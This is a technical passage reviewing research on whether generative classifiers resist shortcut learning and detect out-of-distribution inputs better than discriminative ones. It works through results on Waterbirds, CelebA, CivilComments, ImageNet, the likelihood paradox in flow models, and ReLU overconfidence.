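*On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why learning to reconstruct inputs might spread learning more evenly across the parts of an input. It compares simple classifiers with simple diffusion models on inputs with one part that indicates the label and another that is pure noise. Early in training, the classifier's response to each part grows by a percentage of its current size, while the diffusion model's grows by a roughly fixed amount. Percentage growth compounds, so if two responses start out equal and grow by 10%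 and 5% per step, one is about 105 times the other after 100 steps. If they grow by fixed amounts in the same proportion, the ratio never exceeds 2.

They also trained both networks on handwritten 0s and 1s, each with a patch of random noise beside it. The classifier learned mostly the noise when the digits were faint and mostly the digits when they were stronger. The diffusion model learned both the digits and the noise in each case. Learning both is therefore an advantage when the dominant feature is the wrong one, but the classifier's narrow focus looks better when the dominant feature is the right one.

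Han and colleagues' diffusion model never used the labels, so it was learning p(x), the distribution of inputs overall. Is that enough to protect a classifier? Li, Kumar and Pathak tested this on CivilComments with a transformer that predicts a text word by word. If the label comes before the text, the model learns p(x|y). If the label comes after the text, the model learns p(x) and then p(y|x). They compared both with a model trained only to predict the label:

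| What the model learned to predict | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label from text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Text, then label from text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Text from label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the text made no difference unless the label came first. They concluded that the generative objective doesn't help merely by teaching the model better features in general. I find this the most informative experiment in their paper because the architecture and size were the same in all three cases. However, ordinary accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points.

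In principle, it shouldn't matter whether a model puts the text or the label first. The probability of a text x and its label y together is p(x) p(y|x), which equals p(y) p(x|y) by Bayes' rule, so perfect models of either kind would give the same answers. Any advantage of putting the label first must therefore come from how imperfect models learn from limited data.

A similar result appears in images. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) added a small blue patch to 90% of the photographs of blond people in CelebA. A discriminative network's internal code kept the patch in sharp detail and lost much of the face. Adding a generative model of the image, with a classifier using the same code, was not enough to prevent shortcut learning. Splitting the code in two did help. The classifier was trained on only one part, which absorbed the patch, while both parts together had to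 reconstruct the image. A second classifier, trained on the other part, could then use the hair. The generative model had preserved the information about the hair, but the researchers still had to keep the patch out of the classifier's input.

Even a model of p(x|y) may make little use of the label. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that knowing which of C categories an image belongs to can lower the model's loss by at most log C. With ten categories that is 3.3 bits, while the loss for the whole image is thousands of bits, so a model can describe images very well while nearly ignoring their categories.

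Their basic generative model correctly classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Adding a classification term to its loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but made it a slightly worse model of the images. This weakens the argument that a generative learner must learn the core feature. It has to learn that cows have legs, but it is under much less pressure to learn how a cow's legs differ from a horse's.

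### A model with three kinds of feature

Li, Kumar and Pathak used artificial data to study when the generative approach does better. Each example has a label y of −1 or +1 and three kinds of feature. The core feature follows a normal distribution centred on y, with standard deviation s. The shortcut equals yB with probability r and −yB otherwise, where B is its size and r = 0.9 is its reliability. The noise features follow normal distributions centred on zero and are unrelated to the label.

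Their discriminative learner was logistic regression and their generative one was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the method Efron studied, which fits bell curves with a shared spread. LDA's boundary has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average inputs in the two categories, and Σ is the shared covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a category and how they vary together.

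With s = 0.15, the core feature alone can classify the data almost perfectly. The researchers used 1,026 features, almost all of them noise. LDA and logistic regression had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But LDA did about equally well whether the shortcut was right or wrong, and it gave the shortcut almost no weight even with only 16 training examples. Logistic regression gave the shortcut substantial weight until it had thousands of examples. It also put more weight on the noise than LDA did, which fits the max-margin account.

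With fewer examples than features, Σ has no ordinary inverse, so any program that calculates these weights has to substitute something for it. Some of LDA's performance with 16 examples could depend on that substitute, so I am cautious about the results from the smallest samples.

When the researchers raised s to 0.6, making the core feature noisier, the result reversed, and LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary test data and on data where the shortcut was wrong.

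They then varied the size of the shortcut and the amount of noise, with 32 training examples, and recorded which method did better at each setting. They call the resulting maps generalization phase diagrams:

- With a lot of noise, logistic regression overfits, and LDA is better on both ordinary and shifted data.
- With little noise, logistic regression is better on both.
- In between, if the shortcut has the right size, logistic regression is better on ordinary data and LDA is better on shifted data.

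The remaining combination, with LDA better on ordinary data and logistic regression better on shifted data, almost never occurred. As s increased, LDA relied more on the shortcut and the noise. Li and colleagues also place real benchmarks in these regions according to which method won, so the diagrams don't predict the outcome for a new dataset.

### The same model with unlimited data

We can calculate how much of LDA's advantage would remain with unlimited data from their model and the formula above, though their paper doesn't include this calculation. The features vary independently within each category, so each feature's LDA weight is the gap between its averages in the two categories divided by its variance within a category.

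For the core feature, the averages are −1 and 1 and the variance is s², so the weight is 2/s². The noise features have no gap between their averages, so their weight is zero.

The shortcut's average in the plus category is rB − (1 − r)B, or (2r − 1)B, so the gap is 2(2r − 1)B. Its square is always B², so its variance is B² − (2r − 1)²B², which simplifies to 4r(1 − r)B². Dividing the gap by the variance gives the weight:

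(2r − 1) / (2r(1 − r)B)

With B = 1, r = 0.9 and s = 0.15, the core weight is 88.9 and the shortcut weight is 4.4. When the shortcut is wrong, LDA still gets the label right unless the core feature is more than six standard deviations from its average, which almost never happens.

With unlimited data, logistic regression does just as well, because its family of models contains the true posterior here and so it finds the correct weights. These are 88.9 for the core feature and ln 9, or about 2.2, for the shortcut, since a shortcut that is right nine times out of ten gives odds of 9 to 1. LDA therefore does better at s = 0.15 only because the samples are finite.

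With s = 0.6, the core weight drops to 5.6 and LDA's shortcut weight stays at 4.4. Take a plus example whose shortcut points to minus. LDA gets it right only if the core feature exceeds 4.4/5.6, or 0.8, which happens about 63% of the time. For logistic regression the threshold is 2.2/5.6, or about 0.4, and it gets about 84% of these examples right. The full comparison includes a classifier that uses only the core feature:

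| Method, s = 0.6, unlimited data | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Average in training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 99.9% | 63% | 96.2% |
| Logistic regression | 99.0% | 84% | 97.5% |
| Core feature only | 95.2% | 95% | 95.2% |

LDA goes wrong because it models the shortcut with the wrong distribution. The shortcut takes only two values, −1 and 1, but LDA models it as a bell curve centred on 0.8 or −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Under those curves, a shortcut value of 1 gives odds of about 85 to 1 in favour of plus, when the true odds are 9 to 1. A generative learner that modelled the two values correctly would get 9 to 1 and match logistic regression at 84%. It still wouldn't reach 95%, because the shortcut is informative in training when the core feature is noisy.

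Li, Kumar and Pathak describe LDA as favoring features that predict the label consistently, and the calculation supports this. But such features need not be core features. At s = 0.6, the core feature and the shortcut have the same spread within each category, and the gap between the category averages is 2 for the core feature and 1.6 for the shortcut, so the two are nearly equally good by LDA's criterion.

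LDA's success at s = 0.15 may also not come from describing the inputs. *Least Squares Linear Discriminant Analysis* notes that, with two categories, LDA is equivalent to a linear regression that predicts the label. Linear regression minimizes squared error, which is (1 − m)², where m is the margin. This penalizes margins above 1 as well as below it, much like the losses that Puli and colleagues recommend for discriminative learners. The same weights can come from a model of p(x|y) or from a suitable loss on the labels, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

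Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. They argue that comparing LDA with logistic regression doesn't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the estimation method. They found the opposite result with neural networks on very similar data.

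## Do generative classifiers hold up better on real shifted data?

Generative models of photographs and text are now good enough to work as classifiers, and since 2023 researchers have compared them with ordinary classifiers on shifted data. In some comparisons the generative classifier does much better. In others it relies on shortcuts more than the ordinary classifier does, and on one dataset two studies got opposite results.

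### Turning a generator into a classifier

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training adds random noise to a photograph and adjusts the network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the label. To classify a new photograph, a program adds fresh noise to it and runs the network once with each candidate label. It repeats this many times and picks the label y with the smallest

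average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖²

Here ε is the noise, xₜ is the photograph with noise at level t, and ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise. The right label tends to give the smallest prediction error because information about what the picture shows helps the network separate the picture from the noise.

With suitable weights on the noise levels, the negative of this average is a lower bound on log p(x|y), up to a constant. But Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) note in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* that those weights make classification worse, so researchers usually weight all the levels equally. The resulting score is only loosely a class-conditional density.

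A language model is easier to convert into a generative classifier. As in the text experiments described earlier, it learns to predict each text from a marker for its label. To classify a text, a program tries each marker in turn and sums the log probabilities of the words, which gives log p(x|y) exactly.

Suppose a comment reads "what an idiot", and "idiot" has a probability of 1 in 200 after the toxic marker and 1 in 1,000 after the harmless one. If the other words are equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 1 in favour of toxic. But only about 11% of comments in CivilComments are toxic. With that base rate, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 3 to 2 against toxic, so the label changes to harmless. Whether a program includes the base rate will matter a lot below.

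A generative classifier can work well without describing its categories well, because only the differences between labels affect its answer. Li, Kumar and Pathak point out that mixing the same unrelated density into every category's p(x|y) changes no predicted labels, as long as the categories are equally common. The more of it you mixed in, the worse the samples would get, but the accuracy would stay the same. Their CelebA model reached about 90% accuracy, averaged over the two categories, when its generated faces still had obvious flaws.

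Diffusion classifiers are also very slow. Scoring one label for a photograph takes 100 to 250 runs of the network, so choosing among 1,000 categories takes at least 100,000 runs unless the program drops unlikely labels early.

### Five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner on four image datasets and one text dataset. CelebA, CivilComments and the Camelyon tissue slides appeared in earlier sections. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) is the shortcut. FMoW contains satellite images, and the mix of regions and the time period both change between training and testing.

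The discriminative image classifiers were ResNets, a common type of vision network. The researchers trained them in the usual way and also with three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Two give extra weight to examples on which a first network does poorly, and the third trains the network on equal numbers of examples from each category.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, standard training | Ordinary accuracy, generative | Shifted accuracy, standard training | Shifted accuracy, best discriminative method | Shifted accuracy, generative |
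|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The shifted figure is accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon and worst-group accuracy for the other four datasets. The generative classifier came first on all five. Its lead over the best discriminative method was 46.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and 12.5 on Camelyon, but only between 0.5 and 4 on the other three.

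Li and colleagues chose models fairly. They picked the settings and the stopping point by class-balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each category) on ordinary validation data, without using shifted data or information about the shortcut. They also tuned the discriminative image models over three network sizes, four learning rates and four settings of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but used default settings for the diffusion models.

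Model size may confound the image comparison, because the diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet had 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. But even the largest ResNet has only about 60 million parameters, and it is a different type of network from the diffusion model. The text comparison is better controlled because the discriminative model was the larger of the two, and the experiment in the previous section used identical architectures.

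The diffusion models also relied on a network already trained on other data to compress their images. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple compression method fitted separately to each dataset, accuracy at the new Camelyon hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They conclude that the pretrained compressor has no consistent effect. This is true across the three datasets they tested, but on Waterbirds the compressor accounts for more than a third of the diffusion models' lead over standard training.

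They also plotted shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy for every training run. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models fell further along the same line as the discriminative ones. The biggest gain in the table therefore comes from a classifier that is better overall, with about the shifted accuracy that its ordinary accuracy would predict. On CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon, where results were noisy, the generative models did better under shift than discriminative models with the same ordinary accuracy. This property, called effective robustness, is the more interesting result for the question here. They also found it on two other image datasets, more strongly on one than the other.

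On CelebA, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a discriminative model, a ResNet pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Pretraining helped, but the generative model still did better.

### Shape, texture and human errors

If you show someone a picture of a dog whose fur has the texture of clocks, they will call it a dog, but many vision networks will classify it as a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

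Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three text-to-image models as classifiers, using prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog" as labels. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, while Parti is autoregressive, meaning it builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. They compared the three with dozens of discriminative models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

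| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Agreement with human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| Largest discriminative model (22 billion parameters) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with diffusion noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

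People average 96% on shape bias. The last column measures whether a model errs on the same images as people do, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Imagen had the highest score of any model, but it still agreed with people much less than people agree with each other.

Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that these models also differed in training data, model size, image resolution and language components, so the table can't isolate the effect of the generative objective. When they added diffusion-style noise to the training and test images of the ResNet-50, an ordinary discriminative network, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%. Noise hides fine texture before it hides overall shape, so training on noisy images may account for much of the generative models' shape bias. But it can't explain the 92% shape bias of Parti, which isn't a diffusion model.

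The noisy ResNet also became less accurate, falling from 56% to 43%, and its errors matched human errors less closely. Shape bias and accuracy also moved in opposite directions in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Going from one prompt per category to 80 lowered its shape bias from 80% to 57% and raised its accuracy from 55% to 71%. A high shape bias is a poor indicator of accuracy on unfamiliar images, even though people have one too.

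### The same data and similar sizes

Sudakov and colleagues made a fairer comparison using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The models were trained on the same photographs, and nearly all were transformers of similar size. The main discriminative model was DINOv2, which learns features from images without using labels, then uses a simple classifier to assign categories from those features.

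They also found that earlier autoregressive image classifiers tend to favour a few local details because they read the pieces of an image in a single fixed order, usually row by row. Their model can read the pieces in any order, so they averaged its scores over many random orders. In a smaller test on ordinary photographs, a model with a fixed order scored 70.1%, while one trained on random orders scored 67.0% with a single order and 76.9% when averaged over twenty.

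These are the results for the larger of their two model sizes:

| Test images | DINOv2 (discriminative) | Diffusion classifier | Any-order autoregressive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 82.7% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 48.6% | 40.2% | 53.0% |
| Sketches | 35.4% | 36.7% | 45.9% |
| Added random noise | 50.0% | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 75.4% | 66.1% | 75.1% |
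| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 34.5% | 15.3% | 23.3% |

The any-order model does clearly better on three kinds of shift and clearly worse on the last one. The diffusion classifier, the type that did well on Waterbirds, roughly ties DINOv2 on sketches and noise and does worse on the other shifts. Among the smaller models, an ordinary supervised transformer beats the diffusion classifier on all five tests where it has a score.

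Generative models also vary widely among themselves, so knowing that a classifier is generative helps very little in predicting how it will do on these tests. On renditions, two autoregressive models that read images in a fixed order scored 22% and 25%, less than half the any-order model's score. On noisy images, one generative model scored 5%.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) makes a similar comparison with a different autoregressive model, which beat ResNets on ImageNet-A but had no noticeable advantage on the other shifted sets. A diffusion classifier did very well on sketches, while two other generative classifiers didn't, and the paper suggests that the benefit comes more from training on noise removal than from the generative objective. The later results complicate this explanation, because the any-order model has the best score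 on sketches but never learns to remove noise. It learns to predict missing pieces from a random selection of the others, and Sudakov and colleagues show that its objective matches that of a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden pieces. Perhaps training to recover images from damaged or partial versions helps, but nobody has isolated its effect.

### When the density model relies more on the shortcut

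Kasa and colleagues (2026) designed a comparison in which little but the objective changed. They used artificial data much like that in the previous section, again with a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters and the generative one had 18,440. The generative network learned the density of the features within each category by predicting each feature from the label and the features before it. Both networks had the same depth, width, optimizer and stopping rule.

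The discriminative network learned an almost straight boundary that followed the core feature. The density model's boundary was curved and distorted in favour of the examples where the shortcut worked. The density model was less accurate on the worst group at every training-set size tested, and more data didn't fully solve the problem. A pair of small transformers gave a similar result.

They explain this by noting that a density model has to represent everything about the inputs, including the shortcut. That can't be the whole explanation, since a perfect discriminative learner would use an informative shortcut just as much. This density model must also have approximated the data poorly.

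A likely cause is that the network outputs the centre and spread of a single bell curve at each step, while the shortcut's distribution has two humps within each category. In the plus category, 90% of the examples are in a hump on the plus side and 10% in one on the minus side. Looking at the other features first doesn't help, because within a category they don't indicate which hump an example is in. The model is therefore misspecified regardless of feature order, network size or amount of data.

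Suppose the humps are at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best single bell curve for the plus category is then centred at 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.78, and the curve for the minus category is its mirror image. These curves give odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of plus when the shortcut value is 1, and about 190 to 1 when it is 2. The true odds never exceed 9 to 1, so the density model gives the shortcut too much weight, much as LDA did in the calculation with unlimited data.

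This inference comes from the model's design, and Kasa and colleagues did not test it. A density model with two bell curves per feature would be an easy way to do so. The inference fits their finding that extra data didn't help enough, and it also applies to their generative transformer, which outputs single bell curves too.

This doesn't explain every result, though. As more noise features were added, up to 64, the density model's performance fell to nearly random. The noise is bell-shaped, so the model can represent it exactly. The problem is probably that small errors in each feature's curve add up in the log odds, as they do in Ng and Jordan's analysis of naive Bayes. This is a weakness of density models, but it isn't reliance on a shortcut, because a classifier that used only the shortcut would still be right 90% of the time on ordinary data.

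### Film reviews in Shakespearean English

Language models can assign any probability to any word, so the bell-curve problem doesn't apply to them. Kasa and colleagues also tested sentences from film reviews. They had a language model rewrite each sentence in either Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English while keeping its sentiment. In the most extreme training set, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were in mock-Shakespearean English. At test time, the style was random.

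The discriminative model was BERT, which reads a whole text at once, and the generative model was GPT-2, which predicts the text word by word from the label. In the 90/10 setting, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2. The gap widened steadily as the correlation grew, and appeared at every model size, with and without pretraining.

Both models have a reported overall accuracy of about 90%. That figure must come from data in which the styles still matched the labels, because a model that gets one of four equally large groups entirely wrong can't exceed 75%.

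Kasa and colleagues argue that the failure can't be explained by GPT-2 simply being bad at Shakespearean English, because that would hurt positive and negative Shakespearean reviews alike, whereas the failure was concentrated where style and sentiment conflicted. That seems right. But BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture and pretraining, and the text experiments used a single random seed. The researchers treat the result as supporting evidence for the controlled tests, not as proof of what the objective does. Worst-group accuracy was also only 27%, which is hardly safe.

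### An older warning from images

In 2022, Yang and colleagues, who built Chroma-VAE, had already found cases where generative modelling didn't prevent shortcut learning. In one of their tests, classifiers had to sort red or green handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so a classifier that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the shifted test.

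An ordinary classifier scored 17.8% on the shifted test. Adding a generative model of the image that shared the classifier's internal code lowered the score to 13.2%. Training the generative model first and then fitting a classifier to its code gave 11.4%. Chroma-VAE, which isolates the shortcut in one part of the code and classifies from the rest, scored 72.4%.

This test is hard on every learner, because colour really is the better predictor in the training data.

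The CelebA test with the blue patch is more damaging to the generative side, because a fuller description of blond people did nothing to reduce the generative classifier's dependence on the patch. Hair alone allows about 95% accuracy there, and this time the researchers included a model of p(x|y), the kind of classifier that Li and colleagues recommend. When they moved the patch to the people who weren't blond, the generative classifier's accuracy was 3.95%, compared with 4.45% for the ordinary classifier. When they left the patch out, the generative classifier got 61.2% and the ordinary one got 90.9%.

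Generator quality may be one reason these results conflict with the later ones. Yang and colleagues used variational autoencoders, older generative models that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it, usually with some blur. They say that better generators, such as diffusion models, might do better. If so, generative classifiers may need a very good model of the inputs before they have any advantage, which fits the spread among the ImageNet models.

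### Medical images

There is little evidence from hospitals, where this kind of robustness would clearly be useful. Yang and colleagues built a set of 20,000 chest X-rays from two sources, with pneumonia common in one and rare in the other. An ordinary classifier learned to recognize the source, so its accuracy was 85.0% on average but only 10.3% on the worst group. Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy to 57.8%, but its average accuracy was only 59.9%. The researchers attributed the drop in average accuracy to a generative model that couldn't model X-rays well.

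Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models Are Medical Image Classifiers That Provide Explainability and Uncertainty for Free*, report that diffusion classifiers are competitive with the best discriminative ones on chest X-rays and skin-cancer images. This accuracy result doesn't settle what happens when a shortcut stops predicting the label. Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025) studied that question directly, in what they called an initial investigation with synthetic brain scans. Kasa and colleagues list that study among the sources of the growing belief that generative classifiers resist shortcuts. Synthetic scans let researchers control the shortcut, but they still need to show that the result holds for real patients. For now, the strongest medical result in favour of generative classifiers on real images comes from Camelyon, where Li and colleagues found that a generative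 model did much better at the new hospital than a model 5.5 times its size.

### Opposite results on the same comments

Both Li and colleagues and Kasa and colleagues tested CivilComments, and both tried the three ways of training a transformer compared in the previous section. The figures from Kasa and colleagues are for models with 30 million parameters and no pretraining, which are the closest match to the other study:

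| What the model learned to predict | Worst group, Li and colleagues | Overall, Li and colleagues | Worst group, Kasa and colleagues | Overall, Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from text | 35.7% | 91.4% | 43.3% | 91.7% |
| Text, then label from text | 35.4% | 91.7% | 52.9% | 91.6% |
| Text from label | 61.4% | 79.8% | 27.1% | 89.7% |

The generative method is the best of the three in one study and the worst in the other. Neither pretraining nor model size explains the difference. None of these models were pretrained, and Kasa and colleagues got much the same pattern with pretraining (32.8% for the generative model and 44.8% for BERT). The generative model in the other study had at most 42 million parameters.

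The overall accuracies give a better clue. Because 88.6% of the comments are harmless, a program that labels every comment harmless is 88.6% accurate. Li and colleagues' generative model is only 79.8% accurate, so it must label many harmless comments toxic. Kasa and colleagues' generative model is barely above 88.6%, so it probably misses most of the toxic comments.

The smallest generative model scored 88.6% overall and 0% on the worst group, with a weighted F1 of 0.833. A program that labels every comment harmless would get exactly the same scores. The 0% therefore doesn't show that the model relies on a demographic shortcut, because such a program misses every toxic comment, whoever it is about. The pretrained generative model scored 88.3% overall, slightly worse than that program.

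So the two generative models may differ mainly in their decision threshold, meaning how strong the evidence has to be before they call a comment toxic. Take an imaginary classifier whose scores for toxic and harmless comments follow two bell curves with equal spread. Suppose that a threshold halfway between the curves gets 80% of each category right. That threshold treats the categories as equally common. Using the real frequencies instead moves it towards the toxic side, and nothing else about the classifier changes:

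| Decision rule | Overall accuracy | Toxic comments caught | Class-balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the categories as equally common | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Use the real frequencies | 91% | 35% | 67% | 0.90 |
| Always answer "harmless" | 88.6% | 0% | 50% | 0.83 |

The first two rows look a lot like the two studies' generative models. This shows that changing the threshold is enough to produce a difference of this size, though it doesn't prove that the threshold caused the conflict.

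The rules for choosing models differ in the same way. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which is higher for the first row. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1. A category's F1 score combines the share of its comments that the classifier finds with the share of comments the classifier puts there that belong. Weighted F1 averages the scores of the two categories in proportion to their frequency. Harmless comments get 89% of the weight, so the second row scores higher, and the 80% classifier scores no higher than the constant answer.

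The papers' formulas don't establish which threshold each model actually used. Li and colleagues give a general rule that includes the category frequencies, but their instructions for text omit them. Kasa and colleagues say their rule assumes equal frequencies, which is hard to reconcile with a model that always answers "harmless". The model may have learned to give comments a lower probability after the toxic marker, having seen only about an eighth as many examples of it. That would have the same effect as a stricter threshold.

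Thresholds also make the comparison within each study less clear. In Li and colleagues' study, the discriminative model trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments reached 58.1% accuracy on the worst group and 90.1% overall. The generative model scored 3.3 points higher on the worst group but about 10 points lower overall. If the discriminative model's threshold were changed so that it labeled more comments toxic, with the same 10-point loss in overall accuracy, it might well beat the generative model on the worst group, unless harmless comments about some group then became its worst case. The effective robustness that Li and colleagues report on this dataset doesn't rule this out, because their plots compare different training runs, not different thresholds for the same model.

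In the other study, the generative model is a weaker classifier overall, so it would probably have a lower worst-group score even if it ignored demographics. To separate this general weakness from reliance on demographics, you would need to compare how many toxic comments each model catches in different demographic groups when both raise the same number of false alarms.

Worst-group accuracy on this dataset varies widely, even between models with the same kind of objective and similar overall accuracy. Li and colleagues report two discriminative transformers, one with 91.4% overall accuracy and 35.7% worst-group accuracy, the other with 90.6% and 53.3%. The 17.6-point gap in their worst-group accuracy is larger than the gap between BERT and GPT-2 in the table above.

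## Can a model of a category tell when an input lies outside it?

When an input, such as the airplane shown to the cat-and-dog classifier, belongs to none of the known categories, a system should flag it instead of choosing a label. A generative learner can base this decision on p(x), the overall density of inputs. But when researchers tried this with good density models of photographs, the models assigned higher density to some unfamiliar pictures than to the familiar ones.

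### Near-certain labels for meaningless pictures

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a population of images and keeps the ones a classifier labels most confidently. Networks trained on handwritten digits soon labelled patterns that look nothing like digits as digits with 99.99% confidence. For a network trained on ImageNet, the researchers used an image generator that tends to produce symmetrical, repeating patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 88%, about the same as for real photographs.

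The pictures had some features of their categories. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The search needed only the features that set a category apart, so it left out the rest of the object.

Adding the fooling images to the training data as a new category helped with ImageNet, where median confidence in new fooling images dropped to 11.7%. It didn't help with digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that discriminative models assign each category a region much larger than the one its members occupy. They suggested that a generative model could reject the fooling images because their p(x) would be low, but the generative models of 2014 weren't good enough to test this on ImageNet.

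### Why confidence can rise with distance

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this overconfidence is built into a common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. For any fixed combination of active and inactive units, the network's scores change linearly with the input. There are finitely many combinations, and each covers a convex region of inputs, so a ray that leaves a region never returns to it. Far enough along any ray, all inputs therefore lie in a single region.

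From then on, the gap between two categories' scores normally grows in proportion to distance. Suppose the score for "cat" rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and the score for "dog" by 0.1. Ignoring constants, the odds in favour of cat are e^(0.2d) at distance d. Confidence in "cat" is then 88% at d = 10 and 99.995% at d = 50, similar to the overconfidence at x = 10 on the number line. The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two categories' scores have identical slopes in any region.

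A radial basis function network instead gives every category about the same probability far from the training data, because its scores are sums of bumps that are centred on the training examples and fade with distance. The runaway confidence comes from the shape of the functions a ReLU network can represent. A learner doesn't need a density model to avoid it, since the radial basis function network is discriminative too.

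The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded. But alarms based on a classifier's confidence still miss many ordinary unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues, who posed the airplane problem, tested such alarms on 14 ImageNet classifiers. When set to let 95% of familiar images through, the alarms also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

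In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether p(x) does better. They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. A flow is a reversible network that turns images into bell-curve noise, so it can calculate the density of any image exactly.

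They report densities as bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits and house numbers needed only 2.39. An image has 3,072 colour values, so house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image on average, even though the model was trained on CIFAR-10. Two other kinds of generative model also gave higher densities to the wrong dataset, as did flows trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet. Averaging five flows changed almost nothing. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per colour value.

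The failure runs in one direction only: a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reproduced this effect with recordings of brain activity, so it isn't limited to images. Resampling made the recordings look smoother, and the model assigned them higher density the more severely they were resampled.

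### Is the model wrong, or the test?

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the values vary less in the house numbers. Shifting any image's pixels towards grey also raised the density the model assigned to it.

Even a perfect model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Suppose each familiar input consists of 3,072 independent values from a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. The log density of an input is a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum averages 3,072 for familiar inputs and 768 for inputs with half the standard deviation, so the log density of the latter is higher by 1,152 on average.

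*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on a formula that makes the trade-off explicit. If P is the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and M the model, then

average log density on P − average log density on Q = [KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M)] − [H(P) − H(Q)]

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and H, the entropy, measures how varied the distribution is. In the example, the first bracket is 977, which favours the familiar data, as it should. But the second is 2,129, because the squeezed inputs are much less varied, and subtracting it gives −1,152. Simple inputs can therefore score higher than familiar ones even when the model fits them badly. Similarly, Serrà and colleagues, cited in the EEG paper, found that density correlates closely with how small a file an image compresses to.

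*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes high scores for unfamiliar images to their backgrounds. Most of an image's log density can come from pixels that have little to do with its subject, such as a patch of plain wall, so an unfamiliar object may score well if its background is easy to predict.

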